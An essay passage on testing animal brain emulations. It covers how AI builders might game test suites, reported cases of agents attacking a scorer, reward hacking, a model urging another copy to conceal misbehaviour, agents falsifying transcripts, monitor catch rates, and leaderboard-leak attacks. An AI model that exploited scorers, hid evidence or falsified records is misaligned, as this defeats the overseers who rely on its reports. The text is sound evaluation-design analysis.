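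AI agents can target the scorer itself. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

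It isn't clear whether more capable builders would take fewer shortcuts. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally took more, although newer Claude models took fewer than an older one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of each feature separately and hidden tests of the features in combination. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but even the strongest did worse on them than on the visible ones, and letting agents work for longer did not reliably close the gap.

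The two results may differ because every *SpecBench* task has an honest solution, which a stronger model is more likely to find, while no *ImpossibleBench* task has one. If so, a capable AI builder might build a faithful emulation when the data allow it and look for shortcuts when they don't. Current scans leave out many synaptic strengths and chemical signals, so there may not yet be a faithful way to pass some animal tests. A faulty test that even a faithful emulation could fail, like OpenWorm's planned network test, could also lead the builder to look for shortcuts.

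*SpecBench* also suggests that the problem is worse on larger jobs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden tests grew by at least about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the program. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and an emulation is a very different kind of program. A closer parallel might be an emulated fly that grooms when dusty and feeds when it tastes sugar, but does neither properly when it is dusty and tastes sugar at the same time.

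### Matching the remedy to the problem

Zhao and colleagues call the gap between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", a term for earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of this behaviour, disagrees that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is in itself evidence of reward hacking, because the program may have bugs or may have overfitted in the ordinary way. In any of these cases, an assessor would know not to trust an emulation with such a gap, but would need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

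| | Example with an emulated fly | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimisation | The builder adjusts synaptic strengths until the fly passes a feeding test | Test conditions that played no part in the tuning, and limit what the builder may adjust |
| Exploiting a flaw in the scorer | The fly produces meaningless output that the scoring software marks as a near-perfect match | Repair the scorer, keep it out of the builder's reach, and score the fly again |
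| Deliberate deception | The builder uses recordings of fly behaviour and reports that it used only the scan | Keep independent records, rebuild the fly from the declared data, and penalise false reports |

Human teams and AI systems can do any of these. Leakage is mostly ordinary optimisation on poorly separated data, and punishing a team for it would be pointless if the rules let the team see the tests. A flaw in the scorer should be fixed whether or not anyone meant to exploit it. Clear instructions and a way to report a faulty test also help, at least for some models.

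Deception is the hardest problem to deal with, because the assessor can't rely on the builder's own account. METR reports that OpenAI shared incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI would probably also notice worse tendencies. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

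Using one AI system to watch another helps only partly. In the *ImpossibleBench* study, language-model monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of shortcuts on simple tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on realistic ones.

### What an assessor can ask of an AI builder

It may be possible to train an AI builder without knowledge of how flies behave, whereas an assessor can't make a human expert on flies forget it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models knew little about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of ability elsewhere. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model of similar size trained to know nothing after that year. Telling an existing model to ignore what it knows is much less effective. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports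 that prompting a model to ignore everything after a given date doesn't reliably remove the later knowledge.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so an AI builder would also have to work without access to the internet or to behavioural recordings. Filtering might be harder for animal behaviour than for biological threats, because a paper on fly feeding may describe both how a neuron works, which the builder needs, and what the fly does when that neuron is silenced, which the assessor wants to test. Someone would also have to train a new model for the purpose that was still skilled enough to build an emulation.

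Starting again is easier with an AI builder than with a human team. An assessor could give the AI a scan of a worm, save the result, erase the AI's memory and give it another scan. The assessor could do the same with many artificial brains, like those Carboncopies proposes. A human team would need much longer and would carry lessons from each brain to the next.

But the company could still tune the AI builder between runs. Aygün's team developed their search system on Kaggle competitions before applying it to science. A company that developed its builder on worms and flies in the same way could end up with a method that suits those animals, even if the builder retained no data about them. The assessor would have to freeze the builder as well as the emulation.

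An AI builder can also leave a much fuller record than a human team, whose abandoned ideas and informal decisions may leave no trace. The AI agents in *Morpheus.AI* (2026) built, ran and revised computer models of living tissue without human intervention, and the researchers kept files from every attempt so that they could audit each revision. Such records matter because reading a paper may not reveal its errors. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four papers that used machine learning to predict civil wars, and say that nobody could have caught it by reading the papers. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than a decades-old statistical method.

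A complete log is useful only if the builder can't alter it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated, though always on a small scale. The assessor's own system should therefore create the log and store it where the builder can't access it. The assessor would then know how many variants the builder tried and what data it used, even if the finished code were hard to understand. The best program from Lueckmann's unconstrained search was hard to understand because its internal variables didn't correspond to parts of the fish's circuit.

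Under the strictest rule, the builder would work from the scan alone, with no recordings to tune toward. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) presents a fly model built in roughly this way. Claude models wrote parts of the code, which the researchers then reviewed. The rule would apply equally well to a human team, but it would be easier to enforce with an AI builder, since the assessor could control every file the system receives. It might also be too strict for today's scans. Even the more successful search on simZFish needed recordings of neural activity to work out connection strengths. An assessor could allow those recordings and withhold recordings of behaviour.

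### What nobody has measured

No study has had AI systems build animal emulations and then tested the emulations on a hidden suite. In *EurekaBench* (2026), AI agents run experiments on existing models of worm circuits instead of building new ones. The rates of shortcut-taking come almost entirely from programming, where agents often work on the same computer as the tests. Agents would have fewer chances to take shortcuts if the assessor ran the animal tests elsewhere. The programming studies tested AI agents, not people given the same impossible tasks, so they don't show how much more often an AI builder would take a shortcut than a human team.

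Researchers could test this directly by giving human teams and AI builders the same scan, known tests and budget, then measuring how far each one's score falls on hidden tests. They could give only some of the AI builders access to behavioural data, to see how much withholding it reduces overfitting. simZFish would be a reasonable place to start, because the researchers could also check each builder's wiring against the real circuit.

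## Would a larger suite make tuning harmless?

A larger suite would make tuning less harmful, but only if the added tests catch wrong models that the existing tests miss. More tests of the same kind may catch very few of these models.

Tuning toward a test is a problem because an unfaithful emulation can pass it. The case for a larger suite is that if the tests were so broad and hard that only a faithful emulation could pass them all, a builder who tuned an emulation to pass them would end up with a faithful one, even if the builder had seen every test.

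### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021) named this idea the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. They define task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B, so A can't have more solutions than B. For example, many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories, so any two that can are more likely to work alike. Since monkeys also recognise objects in cluttered scenes, a network that does so is more likely to resemble a monkey's visual system.

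On this view, an assessor should avoid simplified tasks. Finding food in a cluttered, changing enclosure would be a better test of an emulated mouse than walking down a corridor.

Cao and Yamins call their approach a heuristic and don't claim that any task has a unique solution. A larger suite can reduce the number of solutions and still leave a great many. If a model has p adjustable numbers and must match c independent measurements exactly, the settings that succeed generally form a space with p − c dimensions. OpenWorm proposes to tune 512 channel strengths in its worm. With 100 independent measurements to match, there would still be 412 independent directions in which a developer could make small changes without affecting the scores.

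Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems about layered artificial neural networks. One theorem concerns two networks whose activity matches in two neighbouring layers once we allow for a linear transformation, which mixes and rescales the units. It shows that many individual units in the earlier layer must then match too, up to scale. The share that must match is at least

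m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of nonlinear units that the task forces the layer to use. If a task needs at least 900 units from a layer of 1,000, at least 90 percent must match. If 50 would be enough, the theorem guarantees only 5 percent.

Another theorem comes closer to what an assessor wants to know. If two networks agree at their final layer and have no redundant units, their earlier layers will almost always agree too. But nobody has established that brains lack redundant units, and Yamins and Nayebi leave that question to future work. The theorem also compares the networks only on the task's inputs. And if the final layers agree only approximately, the mismatch can grow with each earlier layer. For example, if it could double at every layer, it could be 32 times as large five layers earlier.

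Similar activity doesn't imply similar wiring, either. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments in which harder tasks made the activity of recurrent networks more alike but their connection strengths more different. That difference may not matter to someone who only wants the right output, but it matters a lot for a human emulation, because its builders would reuse the rule that set those strengths.

The principle is also weaker when builders tune toward everything. Researchers in this tradition usually train a network on a task and then compare it with brain recordings that played no part in the training, so a match is surprising and needs an explanation. If a builder tunes toward both the task and the recordings, the tuning is an obvious explanation for the match.

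### A mouse model that generalised

Still, fitting a model to broad data can make it accurate on other data. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial neural network to predict activity in the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. The network's inputs were the video and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. They trained a shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. Then they froze the core and fitted the rest of the network to new mice, again using only natural videos.

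The fitted models also predicted responses to flashing dots, drifting striped patches, moving noise and other stimuli absent from their training. Wang and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. Models fitted to a new mouse's responses to 16 minutes of video scored above 0.55 on the striped patches. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of video to do as well. For neurons that responded strongly to a particular orientation, the model's estimate of that orientation was typically off by 4 degrees.

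The numbers the model fitted for each neuron even contained some information about anatomy, although its training included no anatomical data. From these numbers, Wang and colleagues could identify which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance.

This is good evidence for the reply. An assessor who had seen only the natural-video results and expected the model to handle dots and stripes, which are quite unlike the training videos, would have been broadly right. The predictions were still far from exact, since a score of 0.55 corresponds to only about 30 percent of the variation that a model could explain.

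However, the model is a general-purpose network, not an emulation. Its simulated neurons take their activity from the shared core and don't connect to each other. If an assessor silenced one, the others would continue unchanged, whereas in a real mouse some would change. The model would therefore fail a simple perturbation test. Its training data were broad only in the content of the videos, and all the new tests also involved showing pictures to a mouse whose head was held still. A suite that varied only the pictures could be enormous and still not reveal that the model lacks the mouse's mechanism.

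### One rhythm from many circuits

Very different models of a circuit can pass the same tests of its normal output. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of a circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomach of crustaceans. The versions differed in synapse strengths and cell properties, and versions with widely different settings produced virtually indistinguishable activity. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different mechanisms can do the same job.

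Making the test stricter may not remove the degeneracy. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* is a later study of models of the same circuit. One collection of models met basic criteria for the rhythm but included eight distinct firing patterns. A second collection also had to meet criteria for realistic timing, and all of its models fired in the same order. Yet seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94 percent of their allowed ranges. The second collection was too small to show whether the parameters had to vary together, so builders may have less freedom than these ranges suggest.

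In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can tell us that real animals vary this much. Real animals might, because circuits with different properties could end up doing the same thing if neurons adjust their own ion channels and synapses to maintain a target level of activity. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) describes evidence that neurons make these adjustments.

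If real animals do vary so much, unusual parameters don't prove that an emulation is unfaithful. But an assessor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a builder can arrive at an unusual combination of parameters whether or not any crab has it. The assessor needs to know whether models that agree on the normal rhythm still agree when something changes. For example, if two circuits produce the same rhythm but depend on different electrical currents, a drug that blocks one of those currents could stop the rhythm in one circuit and barely affect it in the other.

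### Counting the independent tests

Suppose a suite has seven tests, and each lets through a tenth of the wrong versions of a model. Of 20 million wrong versions, about two would pass all seven tests if the tests were independent, but two million would pass if the tests all measured the same thing. An assessor therefore has to check how much the tests overlap, and tests of a worm's movement probably overlap a lot.

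Stephens, Johnson-Kerner and colleagues (2008), in *Dimensionality and Dynamics in the Behavior of C. elegans*, filmed worms crawling freely and recorded the body's angle at 100 points from head to tail. Four shapes, mixed in different amounts, accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in posture. Two of the shapes together make the wave that travels along a crawling worm, and the wave's speed predicts how fast the worm crawls. Another shape bends the middle of the body into a turn, and the last mostly affects the head and tail. The same four shapes accounted for about 95 percent of the variation when intense heat made the worms try to escape.

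Later work broadly agrees, with some exceptions. *Deriving Shape-Based Features for C. elegans Locomotion Using Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (Gyenes and Brown, 2016) applied several other mathematical methods and also found that about four dimensions describe the worm's shape. In *Whole-organism behavioral profiling reveals a role for dopamine*, which studied worms on food, the top four shapes accounted for 87 percent of the variation. *Resolving coiled shapes reveals new reorientation behaviors in C. elegans* points out that the original method could not reconstruct coiled postures. A suite that relied on that method would therefore miss errors in how an emulated worm coils.

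The four numbers in OpenWorm's movement tier (speed, wavelength, frequency and amplitude) all describe the same travelling wave. If a worm doesn't slip, its speed roughly equals the wave's frequency times its wavelength, so a model that gets both of those right will probably get the speed about right too.

We can put a rough number on the overlap. If every pair of n measures has the same correlation r, one common estimate of the effective number of measures, called the participation ratio, is

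n / [1 + (n − 1)r²]

With a correlation of 0.8, four measures count as about 1.4 independent measures and ten count as about 1.5, so adding six more of this kind would achieve almost nothing.

The assessor should calculate these correlations across a range of wrong models, not across healthy worms. Two measures may be correlated in healthy worms because the nervous system and body both work properly. A wrong model might still get one right and the other wrong, in which case both are worth testing.

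A worm can also combine the same four shapes in many different sequences, so its postures alone don't fully describe its behaviour. Stephens and colleagues gave worms pulses of heat too weak to cause pain. The worms then turned away from the side their heads were swinging toward, whether belly or back. When the researchers averaged the responses without regard to head position, the effect disappeared. Pulses timed to the head swings changed the direction of 13 out of 20 worms, compared with 1 out of 20 for randomly timed pulses.

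An emulated worm could match every average of normal crawling and still fail this test, because passing requires the right connection between the heat-sensing neurons and the body's rhythm. One such test may be more useful to an assessor than a dozen more averages.

### What a connectome leaves open

A builder who has to use the real connectome has less freedom than one who can choose every connection. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, examined how much less. They made a simulated "teacher" network to stand in for a real brain, then trained a "student" network to reproduce its activity. The student had the same connections and connection strengths as the teacher, but training had to find the properties of its neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input.

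The shared connectome often did little to constrain the activity. Students with the same wiring as the teacher could do their training task while their neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. An assessor who checked only the wiring and the output would have passed them.

But when the students also had to match recordings from a small, well-chosen set of the teacher's neurons, they tended to reproduce the activity of the unrecorded neurons as well. The number of recordings needed depended more on how many dimensions the network's activity had than on how many neurons it contained. If the network's connections are also free to vary, matching the recorded neurons gives much less assurance about the others.

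This is probably the most encouraging result for someone who wants to tune an emulation safely. It suggests that a suite should include recordings from a carefully chosen set of neurons, and that the assessor should score the emulation on other neurons. But the students' equations had the same basic form as the teacher's, an advantage that builders lack. A model's equations may leave out some of the ways a real nervous system works, as with the worm's neuropeptides. For a human brain, builders might not have enough recordings to use this method.

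### Do internal measures escape the problem?

If different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, the obvious remedy is to test the model's internal activity as well. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should match both an animal's behaviour and its neural activity as closely as another animal of the same kind would.

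The assessor chooses a measure of the distance between two sets of responses, then uses it to compare every pair of animals and to compare the model with each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the animal-to-animal and model-to-animal distances, and the model-to-animal distances aren't systematically larger.

Comparing the model's distances with the variation between individuals makes sense, since a fly emulation doesn't have to resemble a fly more closely than other flies do. But if a model passes whenever the assessor finds no significant difference, the test is easiest to pass when the data are poor. With three animals and a symmetric measure, there are three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. Even if all the model's distances were larger, a standard two-sided rank test would give a p-value of 0.10, so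 no model could fail this part of the test at the usual 5 percent level. The check for systematically larger distances helps, but the assessor still has to decide how much larger is too much.

The answer also depends on how the match is measured. Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks models by their match to the brain, began with areas of the visual system and later added language. Such rankings often use linear predictivity. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a model's units to each recorded neuron or small brain region, using responses to some of the images, then test how well the sum predicts responses to other images. The weights give a model many ways to match the brain, because they can combine a useful signal that is spread across thousands of units in any proportion.

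*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026) tested 47 image and video models against brain scans of ten people watching short videos. In most regions, several very different models were effectively tied for first place. The best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. This may be partly because brain scans are noisy and a model's units are not. Even so, a test is no longer useful for telling good models from bad ones when a model can look more like a human brain than another human brain does.

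Höfling and colleagues then devised a stricter test. Each region of the brain resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern of resemblances is very stable from one person to the next. If a layer of a model corresponds to a region, its activity should resemble the other regions to the same degrees as that region does. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and it distinguished between models that had previously tied. The researchers reused the same brain scans, so they made the suite more demanding without collecting new data.

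Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot", because hard enough tasks should make different measures agree. But they also cite a comparison in which scores from three common measures correlated at only 0.64 to 0.73 across models. They suggest that redundant units or uneven sampling of the brain could explain this. Whatever the cause, a builder who can choose the measure can still pick one that favours their emulation.

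A model without an animal's wiring can also do well on both parts of such a test. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, used an exploration reward to train general-purpose recurrent networks to control a simulated swimmer. They modelled how a larval zebrafish stops swimming for a while after finding that its efforts don't move it. Although they didn't train the networks on brain recordings, they report that their agent reproduced the fish's behaviour and nearly all the explainable variation in the recorded activity of its neurons and astrocytes (a type of non-neuronal brain cell). An assessor who took this match as proof of fidelity would be certifying a model that doesn't contain the zebrafish's circuits.

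### The dispute over grid cells

Research on grid cells shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model matches the brain because of its task or because of its designers' choices. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal is at any point on a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Several groups trained artificial networks to track their position from their own movements, and some units in these networks behaved like grid cells. One interpretation was that the task itself leads a network to develop grid cells, much as contravariance would suggest.

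Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different design choices. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid cells, so the task alone did not force the networks to use the brain's solution. The result depended on details such as how the modellers encoded the position the network had to report, and grid cells appeared reliably only with particular encodings.

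In a reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, including Yamins and Nayebi, argued that the appearance of grid cells was not fragile. Earlier theory had predicted which choices would produce the cells, and they appeared under those choices.

The two sides agree that design choices matter but disagree about whether the successful ones are well motivated. Having a theory in advance makes those choices less arbitrary, but an assessor usually sees only the finished model. If a builder knows that the suite includes a test for grid cells, it can try one encoding after another until they appear, and the model may look the same as one whose builder chose the encoding for a good reason. Models of the brain region that contains grid cells also do well on general internal measures. Feather and colleagues cite work in rodents in which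 such models matched an animal nearly as well as another animal did.

### Running the suite on models that should fail

An assessor can measure how easy a suite is to pass by running it on models that are known to be wrong. These control models play the same role as a placebo in a drug trial. Cao and Yamins similarly count a match as evidence only if it is substantially better than the match from various controls.

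Comparing a model with chance isn't enough, because it could beat chance comfortably and still do no better than an untrained network. Yamins and Nayebi note that networks with good designs often predict neural activity well above chance before any training, when their connection strengths are still random.

Different controls reveal different weaknesses in a test:

| Control model | What the assessor learns if it passes |
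|---|---|
| The animal's connectome with its connections shuffled | The test doesn't depend on the specific wiring |
| A random network in the same body | The body or the brain-body interface may be doing most of the work |
| The connectome of another species | Wiring from the wrong animal is good enough |
| A general-purpose network trained on the same data | The test rewards prediction and doesn't require the animal's mechanism |
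| The right connectome with deliberately wrong neuron properties | The test misses errors that the connectome leaves open |

A test that these models pass can't be used to tell faithful emulations from unfaithful ones, however realistic the test looks. The digital sphinx, which had a worm's brain in a fly's body, was in effect a control from another species, and it passed a test of steady walking.

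The controls must get the same amount of tuning as the emulation. If the builder adjusted 500 parameters to make the emulation pass, the assessor should adjust 500 parameters in each shuffled version too. Otherwise the emulation might score higher only because it was tuned more. An untuned control can still show that a test is too easy by passing it, but its failure doesn't show that the test is hard.

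The results also let the assessor estimate how strongly a pass indicates a faithful emulation. If 100 independent shuffled models all fail, the true pass rate for such models is probably below about 3 percent (with 95 percent confidence). If faithful emulations pass 95 percent of the time, a pass is then at least 32 times as likely from a faithful emulation as from a shuffled model. If half of the shuffled models pass, a pass is only 1.9 times as likely from a faithful emulation.

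That ratio applies only to the kind of wrong model the assessor tried. A fully shuffled brain is easy to reject, but a builder is much more likely to produce a near miss, with the right wiring and the wrong neuron properties, so near misses are the most useful controls. The assessor should also run real animals through the suite and score them as if they were emulations, because a test that healthy flies often fail would also reject good emulations.

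An assessor can use near misses to decide which tests to add. A computer could search for two models that both pass the current suite but disagree as much as possible about how a fly behaves in some new condition, such as being hungry, dusty and too warm at once. Testing real flies in that condition would rule out at least one of the models. This is a better way to enlarge a suite than adding whatever is easy to measure, but once builders know about the new condition, they can tune to it too.

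## How long does a held-out test stay informative?

An assessor can respond to tuning by holding out some of the tests, which means letting builders know what kind of test to expect but keeping the data secret. For example, the builder of a fly emulation might know that the suite includes feeding tests, but not which neurons the assessor silenced or what the flies then did. A held-out test is most informative the first time anyone uses it, because builders can learn something about the hidden data from every score the assessor reports and use what they learn in the next version.

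### How scores leak hidden data

Suppose a hidden test covers 100 types of neuron and asks whether silencing each type stops a fly from feeding. A builder submits 100 predictions and learns that 70 are right. The builder then changes one prediction and submits again. A score of 71 means the new answer is right, and a score of 69 means the old one was. After about 100 more submissions, the builder would have every answer without learning anything about how flies work.

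*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers that doesn't require working through the answers one at a time. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that got more than half right, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. In a simulation with 12,000 questions, 4,000 of which counted toward the public score, the final answers scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

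People can do something similar by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who wants to predict a label from 10,000 variables. The variables and labels were random, so no method could be right more than 50 percent of the time. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in both the training data and the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into a predictor. This predictor appeared to be over 63 percent accurate on the same held-out data. A builder follows much the same procedure by trying many small changes to a mouse emulation, keeping those that raise the hidden score and combining them.

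### How fast the error grows

Call each submission, together with the score that comes back, a query. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the standard results for k queries on n independent test cases, leaving out constants. If the builder fixes all the submissions before seeing any score, the largest error in the scores grows in proportion to

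√(log k / n)

If each submission can depend on earlier scores, the error in the worst case grows in proportion to

√(k / n)

With 10,000 cases and 100 queries, these come to about 0.02 and 0.10, so the best score might be about 2 or 10 percentage points too high, respectively.

The smaller error comes from luck in picking the best of many. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this error for 14 language-model benchmarks, treating the models as a fixed pool, and adjusted the top scores by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The larger error applies to a builder who designs each submission to learn as much as possible from the scores.

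Both formulas assume that the test cases are independent, but repeated trials on the same animal are not. Suppose an assessor runs 20 mice through a maze 500 times each, for 10,000 trials. If the correlation between trials by the same mouse is only 0.1, the formula for the effective number of recordings gives about 196 independent cases. More trials per mouse would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of animals divided by the correlation, which is 200 here. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit would be 40. So n is much closer to the number of animals than to the number of trials, and 100 queries could make the scores almost meaningless.

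Overfitting is usually milder in practice than in the worst case, as the retests of ImageNet suggest. Feldman and colleagues deliberately tried to overfit ImageNet's 50,000 test images, starting from a good model. Their best attack gained about 3 percent with 5,000 queries, while the worst-case formula would allow about 32 percent. ImageNet's 1,000 categories make it harder to overfit, and a test of whether a fly feeds would lack that protection because it has only two possible answers.

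*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* mentions later work with better guarantees for analysts who can't fully use what they learned long ago. That limit may describe a human team whose members forget things and change jobs, but it poorly describes an AI builder that keeps every score it has received.

### Reusing a test more safely

Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", which limits what each answer reveals. Applied to an emulation, it would work like this:

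1. The builder measures the emulation's score on data that the builder already has.
2. The assessor's software measures its score on the hidden data and compares the two.
3. If they roughly agree, the software only confirms the builder's own figure.
4. If they disagree, the software returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

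The software also adds noise to the comparison, so the builder can't find the exact threshold. A builder whose emulations don't overfit learns very little about the hidden data and can use it a great many times. According to *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden cases. The method prevented the overfitting when Dwork and colleagues used it to repeat their experiment on random data.

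The mathematical guarantee is much less practical. To give an assessor 100 answers that are all within 10 points of the truth, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of ten disagreements, Dwork and colleagues' theorem would require about 14 million independent cases. Their experiment worked with 10,000 because it used looser settings than the proof needs. With so few queries, using a fresh test for each one would require far fewer cases. A formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a total of about 41,000 for the same accuracy.

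Blum and Hardt's Ladder was designed for competitions, where the best score so far matters most. It compares each submission with the builder's previous best. If the new score is better by a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the builder can't learn from small ups and downs. The Ladder stayed accurate under a version of the majority-vote attack adapted to it. Applying it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition with little overfitting hardly changed the rankings, so it did little harm there.

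The next table compares the error scales, again without constants. The last column is roughly the case of the 20 mice.

| Method | Error scale | n = 10,000, k = 100 | n = 10,000, k = 10,000 | n = 200, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Every score reported, worst case | √(k / n) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Reusable holdout | k^(1/4) / √n | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
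| Ladder, best score only | (log k / n)^(1/3) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Both methods help most when there are many queries and many cases. With 20 mice, neither would make the scores precise enough to be very useful, and even the scores of submissions fixed in advance could be off by 15 points.

The Ladder also protects less well when the assessor reports several measures, as one probably would for an animal suite. An emulation can then set a new record for speed, turning, or some weighted average of the two, and each record reveals more about the hidden data. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that with a fixed number of measures, the hidden data needed for k submissions grows only as log k. Once the number of measures is around log k, which is only about 9 for 10,000 submissions, the data needed grows as √k.

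Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten measures each. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in an average of 49 percent of trials. This rose to 95 percent when the leaderboard showed the separate scores of any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every measure. The attacks used thousands of submissions designed to exploit the leaderboard, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

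### Fewer answers, or only one

An assessor who certifies emulations can report only "pass" or "fail", without publishing a ranking. This helps because, as Dwork and colleagues show, earlier answers that revealed b bits of information can make a lucky pass at most 2^b times as likely as it would be for an emulation chosen without them. A score with 1,000 possible values carries about 10 bits, so in the worst case a single score could raise the chance of a lucky pass from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

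Now suppose the assessor reports only "fail" until an emulation passes, and then stops. Until then, the builder gets the same answer every time, so could have planned the whole series of submissions in advance. If each unfaithful emulation has a 1 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is at most 20 percent, however clever the builder is. But a builder who hears only "fail" doesn't know what to repair.

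Submission limits reduce k directly. Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit. It also rounds scores, but Blum and Hardt point out that it rounded them to 0.00001, which is far too fine to matter. With 4,000 test cases, scores would have to be rounded to about 0.016 to hide ordinary chance variation.

A limit on each builder's queries works only if the assessor knows which builder is behind each submission. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that under the Ladder, the hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A company could submit emulations through subsidiaries, and separate companies could share what they learned. The assessor should therefore count queries across all builders together, or at least across those who might be cooperating.

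The safest policy is to use a test once and then retire it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of competitions and turning the used one into a validation set after each round, which builders can use freely. Builders could still use fly recordings from a retired test to find errors and tune parameters. But a hundred rounds of one-time tests need about a hundred times as much data as one round.

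### Hidden tests in use

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has used one-time tests since 1994. Every two years, participants predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. In the procedure that *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes, laboratories that have worked out a protein's structure, or soon will, tell the organisers before releasing it. The organisers publish only the protein's sequence, participants submit their predictions, and independent assessors score them without knowing who made them. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* describes this as a second layer of blinding.

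In 2024, 110 groups sent CASP more than 128,000 submissions for 101 targets, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. With that many submissions, an ordinary leaderboard would quickly stop being informative. But CASP groups submit before the experimental answers are public, so they can't use one prediction's score to improve the next. At CASP in 2020, the AI system AlphaFold2 often predicted the structure of a single protein about as accurately as an experiment could measure it. People had good reason to believe the result because the answers had not been available to copy.

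Blind tests on future data can lose targets in two ways. The answers can leak while groups are still working, and *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* reports that the seventh round of CASP usually gave human teams only three weeks, to reduce such losses. The answers may also not arrive in time. *Protein target highlights in CASP15* records that the organisers cancelled five of the 98 released targets because no structure was ready. CASP can absorb these losses because dozens of laboratories supply targets, but nothing comparable exists for animal behaviour.

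*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of zebrafish brain activity, holds out data in two ways. The fish saw nine visual conditions. ZAPBench splits the data from eight of them into 70 percent for training, 10 percent for choosing between models and 20 percent for testing. It withholds the ninth, called TAXIS, from training entirely.

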